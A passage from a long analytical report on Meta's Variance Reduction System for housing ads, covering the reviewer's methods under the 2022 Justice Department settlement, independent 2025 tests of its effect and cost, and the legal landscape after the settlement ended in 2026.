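The cut-off is more troubling because its effect changes direction between tests. Guidehouse compared its own results at 60% without noise to Meta's results at 50% with noise, and acknowledged that noise might explain part of the difference. Comparing the two noise-free columns avoids this problem and shows that raising the cut-off lowered coverage by 36.5 points in the first test, raised it by 6.9 in the second, and changed it by less than a point in the other two.

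The large drop in the first test may be partly due to its small sample, since a higher cut-off leaves more people unlabelled and makes the remaining counts noisier. But the second test had a million users, and the cut-off still moved coverage by more than Meta's margin on any race target in the same reporting period.

### Why the firm still verified compliance

The literature Guidehouse cited shows Meta's 50% cut-off was reasonable, but 60% would have been just as reasonable, and the literature does not show which gives a more accurate picture of Meta's ads.

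A better defence is that the targets and the results have to use the same method. If the parties set a target of 80.1% using a 50% cut-off, comparing it with coverage at a 60% cut-off would not show whether the target was met. This argument settles the question of compliance, but it leaves open how evenly the ads were delivered.

It is not quite clear, however, who chose the cut-off. In its first report, Guidehouse relayed Meta's statement that Meta had set the cut-off while working with the Justice Department on the targets. From the second report on, Guidehouse cited the January 2023 agreement for the sampling and the noise, but for the cut-off it cited only a paper Meta had published in 2021.

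Meta defended the noise by arguing that it makes ads look more skewed on average, so the coverage Meta reported was, if anything, too low. To support this, Meta took ads whose counts already contained noise, treated their variance as the true value, added noise again and compared the results. Over 100 repetitions, the added noise raised variance on average and lowered coverage.

This is indirect, since nobody tested the first dose of noise on real ads, but the logic is sound. Noise has the largest effect on ads that look well balanced, and the ads would have looked more balanced before the first dose than they did before the second.

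In October 2023, Guidehouse described an exception that an average can hide. Suppose 100 ads are just below the 10% threshold and 60 are just above it. If noise moves 30% of each group to the other side, 30 ads drop out and 18 come in, so coverage falls. If the group sizes are reversed, coverage rises. Guidehouse found more of Meta's ads just below each threshold than just above it, so noise should have lowered coverage. However, the distribution it examined already contained the noise.

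A year later Guidehouse added a second exception, for data with many ads that have few impressions. When noise would make a group's count negative, Meta records it as zero. Suppose an ad has 300 impressions, none of them to Black users. If the noise typically has a size of 10, Meta records zero about half the time and a positive number the other half, which adds about four false impressions on average. Noise in the other groups' counts complicates the result, but for a group that the ad missed completely, the error can only make delivery to that group look better than it was.

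Guidehouse accepted this practice as reasonable because no ad can have fewer than zero impressions and the differential privacy literature supports it. The effect is small for ads with thousands of impressions, but it matters more for ads that reach no one in a group, which are the ads a fair housing lawyer would most want to find.

### The narrowest pass

In the fourth report, Guidehouse ran its hardest test, which combined all the problems it had found in the real data. It added the 30,063 missing ads, then counted as failures all ads with seriously short samples and all ads whose totals by sex and by race differed by more than 20%. The totals differ when Meta cannot classify some of the people who were eligible for an ad or saw it, for instance because it does not know their ZIP code.

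Under these assumptions, race coverage at the 10% threshold fell to 80.3% for ads with at least 300 impressions. The target was 80.1%, which Meta exceeded by 0.2 points. It also met the other seven targets.

Since the firm assumed the worst about every doubtful ad, the real margin was probably wider. But the firm tested only for faults in the data, not for the effect of a different cut-off or of people BISG had labelled wrongly. Either could change coverage by far more than 0.2 points. By the following period, Meta's reported margin on this target had grown to 3.7 points, so a small change in coverage was less likely to reverse the result.

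### Privacy and what the reviewer could have had

Privacy is a serious reason to keep individual data from the reviewer. A file listing which ads millions of people had seen, with a guess at each person's race, would attract thieves and be dangerous if it leaked. Meta designed its measurements so that no such file would exist. Creating one so the reviewer could check an average would have removed that protection for everyone.

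That argument applies to records about people, but not to several totals from which the public could have learned much more. Meta could have run its own calculation on live ads with both a 50% and a 60% cut-off and given Guidehouse the two coverage figures. Guidehouse could then have reported whether the choice of cut-off mattered for real ads as well as invented ones. Guidehouse could also have written the software for such a test itself, run it inside Meta's systems, and taken away only the totals.

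Privacy is no reason to withhold the coverage figures from before the VRS either. A percentage for all housing ads in the autumn of 2022, for example, would not identify anyone. The parties met every month that autumn to discuss Meta's tests and agree on targets, so they presumably had some such figure.

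## 2025: independent tests of the system on live ads

Guidehouse had no uncorrected ads to compare with the corrected ones. Outsiders can make that comparison, because any advertiser can run the same ad twice and have the VRS correct only one copy. Imana and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Southern California did this in a study published in June 2025. They found that the VRS made delivery much more even by race, but that the corrected ads reached fewer people and cost more per person reached.

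The team also looked for ways in which Meta could meet every target in the settlement without giving anyone better access to housing ads.

### Three gaps in the terms

Under the settlement, Meta calculates variance from impressions, so repeat views by the same person all count. Imana and colleagues imagine an apartment ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, the variance is zero, even though the ad reached 100 men and only one woman. The researchers recommend calculating variance from reach, the number of people who see an ad.

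Meta could do this fairly easily for sex, since it already tells advertisers how many men and women an ad reached. Race is harder, because Meta estimates it for one batch of viewers at a time and then clears the batch, so someone who saw the ad in three batches would count three times. Meta could avoid this by counting each person only the first time they see the ad.

Every ad also counts equally towards coverage, so Meta could leave the ads with the most impressions uncorrected and still pass. The final target for race lets 19% of ads with over 1,000 impressions exceed the 10% threshold. To see how much delivery that could cover, the team took about 32,900 American political ads from 2024 from Meta's public ad library. The largest 19% of these ads had 78.9% of their 1.3 billion total impressions. At the 5% threshold, which 39% of ads may exceed, the largest 39% had 90.3% of the impressions.

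These figures show what the terms allow. Nobody has shown that Meta spared its large ads from correction, and some evidence suggests it didn't. The VRS gets more chances to correct an ad that has more impressions, and Meta warned in 2023 that it might have trouble with small ones. Consistent with that warning, 85.5% of ads with over 1,000 impressions were within the 10% threshold for race in the summer of 2024, compared with 83.8% of all ads with at least 300. But 1,000 impressions is still a small number, so these coverage figures are weak evidence about ads with a million.

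Political ads may also be a poor guide to housing ads, though the team says Meta's published data on advertisers supports the comparison. Guidehouse could have resolved the question with data it already had. Its table listed each ad's impressions, which was enough to calculate the share of impressions that came from ads within each threshold, not just the share of ads. Imana and colleagues recommend that the reviewer make this check and that targets apply separately to small and large ads.

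Finally, the settlement does not forbid levelling down. The team's live ads provided the first outside evidence of whether this happens.

### Running each ad twice

Advertisers switch on the VRS by declaring that an ad is for housing. The team therefore declared one copy of each of its six ads as housing, though the ads were for other things, such as a hair product and golf. To the team's knowledge, Meta does not reject such ads, and the false label harms nobody because it only brings stricter limits.

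Each copy ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget, with website visits as its goal. The ads averaged about 1,500 impressions and each had at least 1,100, enough for the settlement's targets to apply if they had really been housing ads.

Each copy got its own list of 30,000 North Carolina voters so that the two would not bid against each other for the same audience. Every list had equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. The team ran each pair on three sets of lists to measure race and three to measure sex, for a total of 36 paired runs. At $20 an ad, the comparison cost about $1,440.

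Rival advertisers may have bid more for one copy's audience than for the other's, which could distort the result of any one pair. Such differences are unlikely to explain a consistent pattern, because the lists were random and the team repeated every test.

The team inferred race from media markets, as Ali and colleagues had in 2019, but to save money it did not repeat the tests with the races swapped between markets. Some of the apparent racial skew could therefore reflect regional tastes. This affects the estimate of the original skew more than the estimate of the VRS's effect, because regional tastes should influence both copies of an ad alike.

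Declaring an ad as housing may also do more than switch on the VRS. Meta had said it was removing certain inputs related to protected characteristics from its ordinary models for housing, job and credit ads, so the declared copies may have benefited from both changes.

### Variance by race fell sharply

The VRS reduced variance by race from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs, and to below 5% in 15 of them. This was the first outside confirmation on live ads that the VRS reduces variance as the settlement requires.

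Variance by sex was already below 5% in most pairs, and the VRS lowered it further in only some of them. An ad with 1,500 impressions would have an average variance of about 1% by chance alone, so there was little room for improvement.

Only Meta has the data to calculate the eligible ratios, so the team used the average audience of all its VRS ads as a substitute. That audience was 42% Black and 58% white, and 45% men and 55% women.

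The test is partly circular. If the VRS had pushed every ad towards an audience that was 30% Black, the average would have been 30%, and every ad would have shown almost no variance. On its own, the test shows only that the VRS delivers very different ads to audiences with about the same racial mix.

The accounts that Meta matched to the lists seem to have been roughly the right mix of race and gender. Using the midpoints of the size ranges that Meta gives advertisers, the team estimated that the matched users were 43% Black and 45% men. These estimates ignore how active the accounts are, but they do not depend on how Meta delivered the ads.

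The result also makes it less likely that errors in BISG hide real skew, because the team used voters' self-reported race. If wrong labels had badly distorted the VRS's corrections, the racial mix of people shown the corrected ads should have been far from that of the matched users, and for most ads it was not. The test covered Black and white voters in one state, but not Hispanic or Asian users.

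All 18 ads were within the 10% threshold, compared with 85.5% of larger housing ads in Meta's latest published report. This could be luck, since all 18 would pass about 6% of the time if each had an 85.5% chance of passing. The team also measured only two racial groups, while Meta measures four, so an ad has more ways to exceed the threshold in Meta's measurements.

### Job and credit ads got little correction

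Meta had said it was also using the VRS for job and credit ads. To test this, the team ran the hair product ad again on three audiences, declaring it once as a job ad and once as a credit ad. With only two racial groups, the variance is the gap between the Black share of impressions and the 42% baseline.

| How the team declared the ad | Black share of impressions | Approximate variance |
|---|---|---|
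| Not declared | 60–65% | 18–23% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% | 13–18% |
| Housing | 43–44% | 1–2% |

The variance of the job and credit copies stayed above 10%, closer to the uncorrected ad's variance than to the housing copy's. The picture, text and budget were the same, so Meta's system must treat the categories differently.

Imana and colleagues infer that Meta tolerates more variance where it has no legal target to meet. That is the natural reading, but outsiders cannot see the cause. Meta might use weaker multipliers for these ads or start correcting them later, which would matter a lot in a 24-hour test. There could also be a fault that nobody noticed because no reviewer was checking. The team used only one product, so the test cannot show how well the VRS works for job and credit ads in general. Meta could clear this up by publishing its targets and results for those ads, as the team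 recommends.

Meta said it was removing those inputs for housing, job and credit ads, yet the job and credit copies remained heavily skewed. Removing the inputs therefore cannot explain most of the improvement in the housing copy.

### Fewer people for the same money

On average, switching on the VRS reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. Most pairs followed this pattern.

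The two figures largely describe the same change. If a $20 ad reaches 1,000 people without the VRS and 9.82% fewer (902) with it, the cost per 1,000 people rises from $20 to about $22.20, or 11%. Averaging over many pairs could explain the small remaining difference.

Advertisers paid more per person reached for these ads, although Meta had said when it launched the system that changing a multiplier did not necessarily change what advertisers paid. Meta still collected the advertisers' budgets, so the advertisers and the people who no longer saw the ads bore the loss.

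Some of the increase may be unavoidable. Without the VRS, the system tends to deliver an ad where impressions are cheap, so moving some of them to more expensive users raises the average price even if nothing is wasted. At hypothetical prices of $12 per 1,000 Black users and $18 per 1,000 white users, changing the hair ad's audience from 62% Black to 43% Black raises the average cost from $14.28 to $15.42, an increase of 8%. The team did not separate this effect from any waste caused by the design of the VRS.

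The 12% figure may not apply to an ordinary apartment ad. The team chose ads that were likely to skew a lot, and an ad that needs less correction might lose fewer viewers. But it might not, because the system Meta's engineers described adjusts bids just as strongly for a small gap as for a large one. The tests were also short, and the VRS took a few hours to have any effect, so a longer campaign would be corrected for a larger share of its run.

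### Did the VRS level down?

For the hair product ad, the team also reported how many people in each group it reached. Three of the ad's six pairs measured race and three measured sex. In four pairs, the ad reached fewer people in both groups when the VRS was on. In a fifth, one group lost many viewers and the other did not gain a similar number.

(The first published version of the study miscalculated reach and cost for men. The figures here come from the corrected version, and the correction did not change the team's conclusions.)

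Imana and colleagues count the four pairs as levelling down, but three of them are ambiguous because they measured only sex, while the VRS corrects for sex and race at the same time. The hair ad went mostly to Black users, so the VRS would have reduced its delivery to both Black men and Black women. Fewer men and fewer women could then see the ad even if more white users saw it. These pairs show that the ad's total audience shrank, but they cannot show that every racial group lost viewers.

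The three pairs that measured race are better evidence. In one of them, the ad reached fewer Black users and fewer white users under the VRS. This means the VRS can make delivery more even without showing the ad to more people in the group that was missing out, but three pairs for one product cannot show how often this happens with housing ads.

Levelling down is arguably less pointless for housing than for most goods, because only one household can rent an apartment. If an ad reaches 100 white users and 50 Black users, and the VRS cuts the number of white users to 50, each Black applicant has fewer competitors for that apartment. But if the VRS treats every ad this way, people of all groups will hear about fewer apartments, and landlords will take longer to fill them.

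### Why levelling down can pay

In *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery*, Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2024) studied when a platform would choose to level down. They simulated 1,000 men and 1,000 women, each with some chance of clicking on an ad for an opportunity such as a job or a home. The platform could show each person either this ad or a rival one. It tried to earn as much as possible while following a fairness rule, such as showing the ad to equal shares of men and women.

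Suppose the platform earns 20 cents for each click on a housing ad. The best rival ad is worth 3 cents if the user is a man and 15 cents if the user is a woman, because other advertisers pay more to reach women. Without a fairness rule, the platform shows the housing ad to men whose chance of clicking is above 15% (3 ÷ 20) and to women whose chance is above 75% (15 ÷ 20), so far more men will see it.

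The platform can make the audience more equal in two ways:

- It can show the ad to another woman. If her chance of clicking is 50%, the platform gives up 15 cents from the rival ad to earn an expected 10 cents, and loses 5 cents.
- It can stop showing the ad to a man. If his chance of clicking is 20%, the platform gives up an expected 4 cents to earn 3 cents, and loses 1 cent.

In the simulations, when women cost much more to reach than men, the most profitable way to obey the rule was to show the ad to fewer men rather than to more women. In the most extreme cases, it was to show the ad to nobody, which met the rule because neither men nor women saw it.

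Baumann and colleagues then added a second rule requiring the platform to show the ad as many times as it would have without the fairness rule. With both rules, the ad reached more women and fewer men, and the platform bore the cost.

In this model each person gets one chance to see the ad, so the number of impressions equals the number of people reached. On Facebook, Meta could keep impressions constant by showing the ad repeatedly to fewer people, so a similar rule would have to protect reach. Someone would also have to estimate how many people each ad would have reached without the VRS. Meta could do that with its simulator or a control group, but a control group would leave some real housing ads uncorrected.

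The model also leaves out the auction and assumes the platform accurately estimates each person's chance of clicking. Baumann and colleagues add that a real platform could pass the cost on to advertisers unless regulators prevented it.

The simulations suggest why platforms might prefer a different definition of fairness. When women were much less likely than men to click, showing the ad to equal shares of both cost the platform about 4% of its earnings from the auctions involved. Requiring equal click rates among the men and women who saw the ad cost only about 0.01%, as did requiring that men and women who would click had the same chance of seeing it. These two rules cost less because they let the platform show the ad to fewer women if fewer women would click, so they would permit skew that the settlement counts as variance.

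*Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions* (2019) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about how equal delivery would affect platforms and advertisers. It proposes an auction that limits how unevenly each ad's impressions can fall across groups. Advertisers still do best by bidding what an impression is worth to them. In tests, the platform lost only a little revenue even when delivery was perfectly equal, and advertisers reached about as many users as before. But to enforce such limits directly, a platform would have to know each user's group, and Meta has avoided identifying individual users' race.

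### Splitting the budget instead

Imana and colleagues also tested a much simpler way to balance an audience. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, aimed separately at Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used the VRS, again in 36 pairs.

In the vast majority of comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in each group at a lower cost per person. Part of the extra cost of the VRS in these tests was therefore unnecessary for reaching a more even audience. Splitting is also easier to understand, since the advertiser can see how much was spent on each group.

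But equal budgets do not guarantee equal audiences. Suppose it costs $8 to reach 1,000 men and $12 to reach 1,000 women. Spending $10 on each group reaches 1,250 men but 833 women. Spending $8 on men and $12 on women reaches 1,000 of each, but someone has to keep adjusting the split as prices change.

Corpus and Koenecke ran into this problem when they split the budget of the state agency whose Google ads had skewed towards men. For six weeks in January and February 2025, they replaced each of the agency's two campaigns with separate ones for men and women. In the campaign aimed at clicks, men's share of spending fell from 56.3% to 49.9%, but their share of impressions fell only from 55.0% to 52.2%, because women cost more to reach. In the campaign aimed at further activity on the agency's website, the split overcorrected, raising men's share of impressions from 48.6% to 52.6%.

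The researchers also had to decide how to handle people whose sex Google did not know, since campaigns aimed only at men or only at women miss them. Google does not let advertisers target this group separately, so the researchers tried adding it to the men's campaign at some times and to the women's at others. This cost less than leaving the group out, but it barely corrected the skew in the campaign that sought clicks, where men still got 54.7% of the impressions.

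Both kinds of split cost more per impression than the original campaigns. Part of the increase could be seasonal, since the original campaigns ran from April to November and the split campaigns ran in winter. Together, the two studies suggest that splitting a budget can be cheaper than the VRS but still costs more than no correction, although one study used Facebook and the other Google.

Housing advertisers could not split their budgets this way themselves, because Meta does not let them target by sex or race. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta do it for them. Meta already has tools that divide an advertiser's budget automatically, and it estimates race for the VRS.

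To run a separate campaign for each group, Meta would have to assign every user to a group before showing the ad, which it designed the VRS to avoid. Meta would then be openly choosing viewers by race, which it has said may be illegal. It would also need a budget for people whom BISG cannot classify, or they would see no housing ads.

The split campaigns in the test also benefited from public records that gave each voter's race. Meta would have to rely on BISG, which makes many mistakes, so some of the money set aside for Black users would go to white users. Meta would also have to run eight campaigns to cover two sexes and four racial groups, which would leave a landlord with $20 to spend $2.50 for each.

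### Upturn's standards

In an explainer for Upturn, Ebadolahi turned the study's findings into minimum standards for ad delivery and concluded that the VRS falls short of them. The explainer draws on the study, and two of the study's authors gave feedback on it, so it does not independently confirm the results. It goes further than the study by calling for the same protection for ads about insurance, education and health care, and for correction on every protected ground, not just race and sex. It also says advertisers should be able to see what the correction costs them.

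Another of her standards is that a correction's target should not depend on how the platform delivered ads in the past. The settlement does not meet it, because the eligible ratio gives more weight to people who saw more ads in the previous month. If Meta has shown fewer ads to one group, that group's target will be lower too. Dropping the weights would avoid this, but Meta would then have to try to show ads as often to people who rarely open the app as to people who use it all day.

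Ebadolahi also wants platforms to ask people which housing, job and credit ads they would like to see, instead of guessing. Imana and colleagues suggest letting users turn off personalisation for these ads. If users can find the setting, it would help those who think the system has misjudged them. The 2019 budget experiment suggests it would not remove skew caused by price.

### Meta's position and the lack of a repeat test

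Meta does not seem to have published a reply to the study, but its 2023 paper on the VRS addresses some of the same issues. Meta noted there that an ad impression is not the same as the opportunity it describes, because many housing, job and credit transactions happen outside the platform, and Meta may not know which ads helped people. It added that people look for homes in several places, so measuring one platform may miss disparities in the wider market. Both points are fair, but neither justifies counting five showings to one person the same as one showing to each of five people.

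Meta also asked whether advertisers should sometimes be allowed to target groups that have missed opportunities, noting that the current limits on targeting prevent even well-meant outreach of this kind. Housing advertisers would need such an exception to split their own budgets by race or sex.

Nobody appears to have repeated the test of the VRS. The team has published its data and used only tools open to ordinary advertisers, so another group could run the same comparison for a few thousand dollars. Meta could provide much better evidence by publishing the reach and costs from its engineers' two-week experiment on live ads.

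## 2026: the end of court oversight and the law that remains

The settlement's term ended on 27 June 2026, four years after the court entered it. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced this, and Meta does not seem to have said whether it still corrects the delivery of housing ads. By then, the federal government had spent more than a year trying to abandon disparate impact, one of the two legal theories behind the case.

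### An ending that needed no announcement

The court's orders bound Meta only during the term, so they could lapse without anyone filing anything. When the judge approved the settlement in 2022, he also told the clerk to close the case. An ordinary expiry would therefore not appear in the court record.

Either side could have tried to end the settlement early. If the other objected, the two sides would have had to negotiate for at least 60 more days before asking the judge. To extend the settlement, they would have had to ask the judge together, unless he ordered an extension to remedy a violation.

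The last entry in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's list of filings, updated on 3 November 2025, is the judge's approval of the January 2023 letter that set the targets. The list shows no request in the almost three years after that for him to settle a dispute over the reviewer's access to data, punish a violation or release Meta from its duties.

It is a little surprising that no one asked for Meta to be released from the settlement. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against disparate impact liability, which gave agencies 90 days to review existing court settlements that relied on that theory. The Meta settlement was an obvious candidate. It may have stayed in place because the Justice Department had also accused Meta of disparate treatment, so the case did not depend on disparate impact alone.

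Meta's duty to run the VRS and meet the coverage targets ended with the term, as did its court-ordered duties on targeting, undeclared ads and the public ad library.

The government's promise not to sue also ended, so the government could now sue Meta over how it has delivered housing ads since June 2022.

An outsider would struggle to judge whether such a case was justified. The settlement's term contained ten complete reporting periods, but the reviewer's published reports cover only the first five. In December 2023 Meta promised on Austin's page to post future reports there "on an ongoing basis", but the page has not been updated since. Meta's coverage figures for the last 22 months of the term do not seem to be public.

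### Is the system still running?

Meta's rules for advertisers have outlasted the settlement. In November 2026, Meta's *Discriminatory Practices*, part of its advertising standards, still required advertisers to declare housing, job and financial ads. Meta's developer guide, which it updated a month before the term ended, still listed the limits on targeting and the ban on Lookalike Audiences.

ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, compared the 28 June and 1 August versions of Meta's help page on these ad categories and found that Meta had not added or removed any sentences.

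None of this shows what happens after an advertiser declares an ad. The developer guide already omitted the VRS in May, when a court order still required Meta to run it, so the omission is not evidence that Meta has since switched it off. Austin's page still describes the system and has no notice that it has ended, but Meta may have left an old announcement online.

Meta has reasons to keep the VRS. It has already paid to build the system, private individuals can still sue, and switching it off would look bad if anyone found out. Meta also has reasons to drop it, since the correction made test ads more expensive and the present government is hostile to the idea behind it.

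Meta could also leave the system on but let it correct less. This seems at least as likely as a complete shutdown, because Imana and colleagues found much weaker correction when they declared an ad as a job or credit ad than as a housing ad. Only housing had binding targets. If those targets kept the correction strong, housing ads may now get weaker correction too.

Repeating the three pairs of hair product ads used to measure race would cost about $120 and could detect either change. If the copy declared as housing now reached an audience about as skewed as the undeclared copy's, Meta would need to explain why.

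Landlords could do little if the skew returned. Meta limits their targeting, and according to an error message in its developer guide, advertisers in these categories also cannot use bid multipliers, which let advertisers bid more for some users than for others. That ban makes sense as a way to stop advertisers from discriminating, but it also means that only Meta can correct the delivery of a housing ad.

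### Washington turns against disparate impact

Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, directs federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as they can. According to *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the order is based on the principle that equal treatment "guarantees equality of opportunity, not outcomes". The VRS is hard to reconcile with that principle because, under the settlement, it was judged entirely by outcomes.

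Agencies then began removing their own disparate impact rules. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded its disparate impact provisions under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Title VI has little to do with Facebook ads, but HUD's proposal of 14 January 2026 concerns the Fair Housing Act.

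HUD (2026) proposed to delete its disparate impact regulations and leave the subject to the courts. It argued that the regulations had "imposed a presumption of unlawful discrimination when any variance in outcomes exists". That overstates their effect, since a plaintiff must also prove that a particular practice caused the difference.

The proposal was not yet final on 27 April 2026, when *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (Lehman, 2026) described what it would do. In September the National Fair Housing Alliance still said the administration was moving to eliminate the standard.

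Deleting the regulations would not end disparate impact claims, because HUD cannot repeal the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling that the Fair Housing Act itself allows them. Kelly (2026), in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, advises landlords that they must keep checking their policies for discriminatory effects even if the regulations are deleted. However, the 2015 vote was five to four, and the Court has since become more conservative, so a new case could narrow or overturn the ruling.

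HUD's proposal also targets its general rule on discriminatory effects, not the separate advertising regulations that the complaint against Meta partly relied on.

The status of HUD's 2024 guidance on digital housing ads is less clear. In that guidance, HUD warned that a platform's delivery system, not just its targeting menu, could violate the Act. The National Apartment Association reports that HUD has since revoked guidance documents it considered inconsistent with the Act's text. Kelly lists criminal screening, limited English and assistance animals among the subjects on which HUD has retreated, but that does not establish whether HUD revoked the ad guidance. Guidance does not bind judges, but withdrawing it could affect how much a platform decides to spend on fairness.

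The rules for credit ads are also changing. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the federal law against discrimination in lending, has removed or narrowed three long-standing protections in its regulations. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers challenged the changes in federal court on 29 October 2026. Meta extended the VRS to credit ads voluntarily, so weaker lending rules give the company one less reason to keep using it for them.

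The largest practical loss may be HUD's willingness to investigate, since private plaintiffs rarely know which ads they missed.

### Is the correction itself racial discrimination?

The Fair Housing Act protects people of every race. If the VRS lowers an ad's bid for some users because the ad has already reached too many white people, a white user who would otherwise have seen the ad may miss it. A critic could call that disparate treatment and object to the correction for sex on the same grounds.

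No prominent critic seems to have made this argument against the VRS specifically, but Justice Antonin Scalia and President Trump have made similar arguments against disparate impact law in general. In a 2009 case about a fire department's promotion exam, Scalia wrote that the law puts "a racial thumb on the scales" because employers have to look at racial outcomes and act on them. Trump argued in his 2025 order that the threat of liability pushes businesses into racial balancing.

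When the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims in 2015, Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that courts should concentrate on removing the offending practice, by race-neutral means where possible, and that racial targets or quotas could raise constitutional problems. The Meta settlement is in some tension with this advice because, although it set no quota for any group, it set numerical targets for how closely the racial mix of the people shown an ad had to match that of the ad's eligible audience.

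The government answered that Meta had created the problem. When the U.S. Department of Justice announced the targets in January 2023, it described them as part of an effort to hold Meta accountable for "unlawful algorithmic bias". On this view, when a landlord asks Meta to show an ad to everyone nearby, Meta's software skews the audience, and the VRS moves it back towards what the landlord requested. Ebadolahi similarly argues that a platform may break the law when it steers ads by a protected characteristic or a proxy for one, in which case leaving the skew alone would not be neutral.

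This is a good answer for skew that comes from Meta's predictions, but a weaker one for skew caused by rival advertisers' bids, which Meta also designed the VRS to correct.

Meta argues in its defence that the system never receives an individual's estimated race. But the system does respond to behaviour that correlates with race, so a white user whose habits resemble those of most Black users would get the same adjustment as those users. This counts as treating people by race only if acting on a proxy for race does.

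Both the government and critics of the VRS have some trouble being consistent about proxies. HUD accused Facebook of discriminating by using close proxies for protected characteristics in ordinary ad delivery, so the government could hardly argue that proxies are harmless in the VRS. Critics who object to proxies in the VRS should also object to them in the software that skewed ad delivery.

Meta trained its ordinary models to predict clicks, but it trained the VRS to change the racial mix of an audience. If only intentional discrimination is illegal, the VRS is easier to challenge than the skew it corrects. Liability for discriminatory effects gives Meta a reason to correct that skew. A retreat from disparate impact could therefore make it legally safer for Meta to leave the skew in place.

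The correction's defenders can also rebut the charge that it favours one race. The VRS moved the hair product ad's audience towards white users, and it would move the audience away from them for an ad that mostly reached white users. But American courts tend to be suspicious of racial classifications even when they apply to everyone alike.

Now that the settlement has ended, a constitutional challenge to the VRS is less plausible, because the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection restricts governments, not companies, and a federal court no longer orders Meta to use the system. But if a user had sued under the Fair Housing Act during the settlement's term, Meta would have replied that it was obeying a court order. It can no longer give that reply for ads it delivers now.

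### State law, private lawsuits and Europe

The settlement never stopped private individuals or states from suing Meta, and many state laws do not depend on HUD's interpretation of federal law. On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable in housing, lending, employment, education and health care (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). An attorney general can often investigate without waiting for a victim to complain, as HUD did in 2018, so the states are the most natural replacement for the federal government. Suing Meta would cost a state much more than issuing guidance, however.

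In *Liapes v. Meta*, Samantha Liapes, a woman in her late forties, alleged that Facebook had kept life insurance ads from her because of her age and sex. She blamed the targeting tools and the delivery algorithm, which she said itself used both characteristics. In September 2023 a California appeals court let her case go ahead. It held that, on the facts she alleged, Section 230 did not protect the company, because Facebook had helped create the discrimination and had not merely published other people's ads.

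The court was deciding only whether the claim could proceed, and did not find that Facebook had discriminated. The plaintiff sued under the state's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which generally requires intentional discrimination. She met that requirement at this stage by alleging that the software used age and sex directly. A similar claim about recent housing ads would be harder to make if Meta has removed those inputs from its models, as it said in 2023 it was doing.

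*Equal Rights Center v. Meta* avoids that difficulty. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group in Washington, DC, sued in the city's local court in February 2025, alleging that Meta steered ads for for-profit colleges towards Black users and ads for public universities towards white users. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann had found that pattern in their college ads. Washington's human rights law expressly covers practices with a discriminatory effect, so a plaintiff there can bring a disparate impact claim however HUD changes its own rules. The case also concerns education ads, whose delivery Meta never promised to correct.

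European equality bodies have gone further and found that Meta's delivery of job ads discriminated. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights did so in February 2025, in the case that Berty Bannor later described to Anadolu Ajansı. In October 2025, France's Defender of Rights, an official who handles discrimination complaints, found that Facebook's system for showing job ads discriminated indirectly by sex.

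Indirect discrimination is roughly the European counterpart of disparate impact, so neither body had to show that Meta meant to favour men or women. Both held Meta responsible for how its system distributed the ads, even though the advertisers had not asked for a male or female audience. The American government took a similar position in 2022 but has since been backing away from it.

Neither body can force Meta to comply the way a court can. Their findings concern sex discrimination in job ads, not race discrimination in housing ads, and Meta has announced the VRS only for the United States and Canada. The findings therefore don't directly help American renters, though the same reasoning could carry more force if a European court adopted it.
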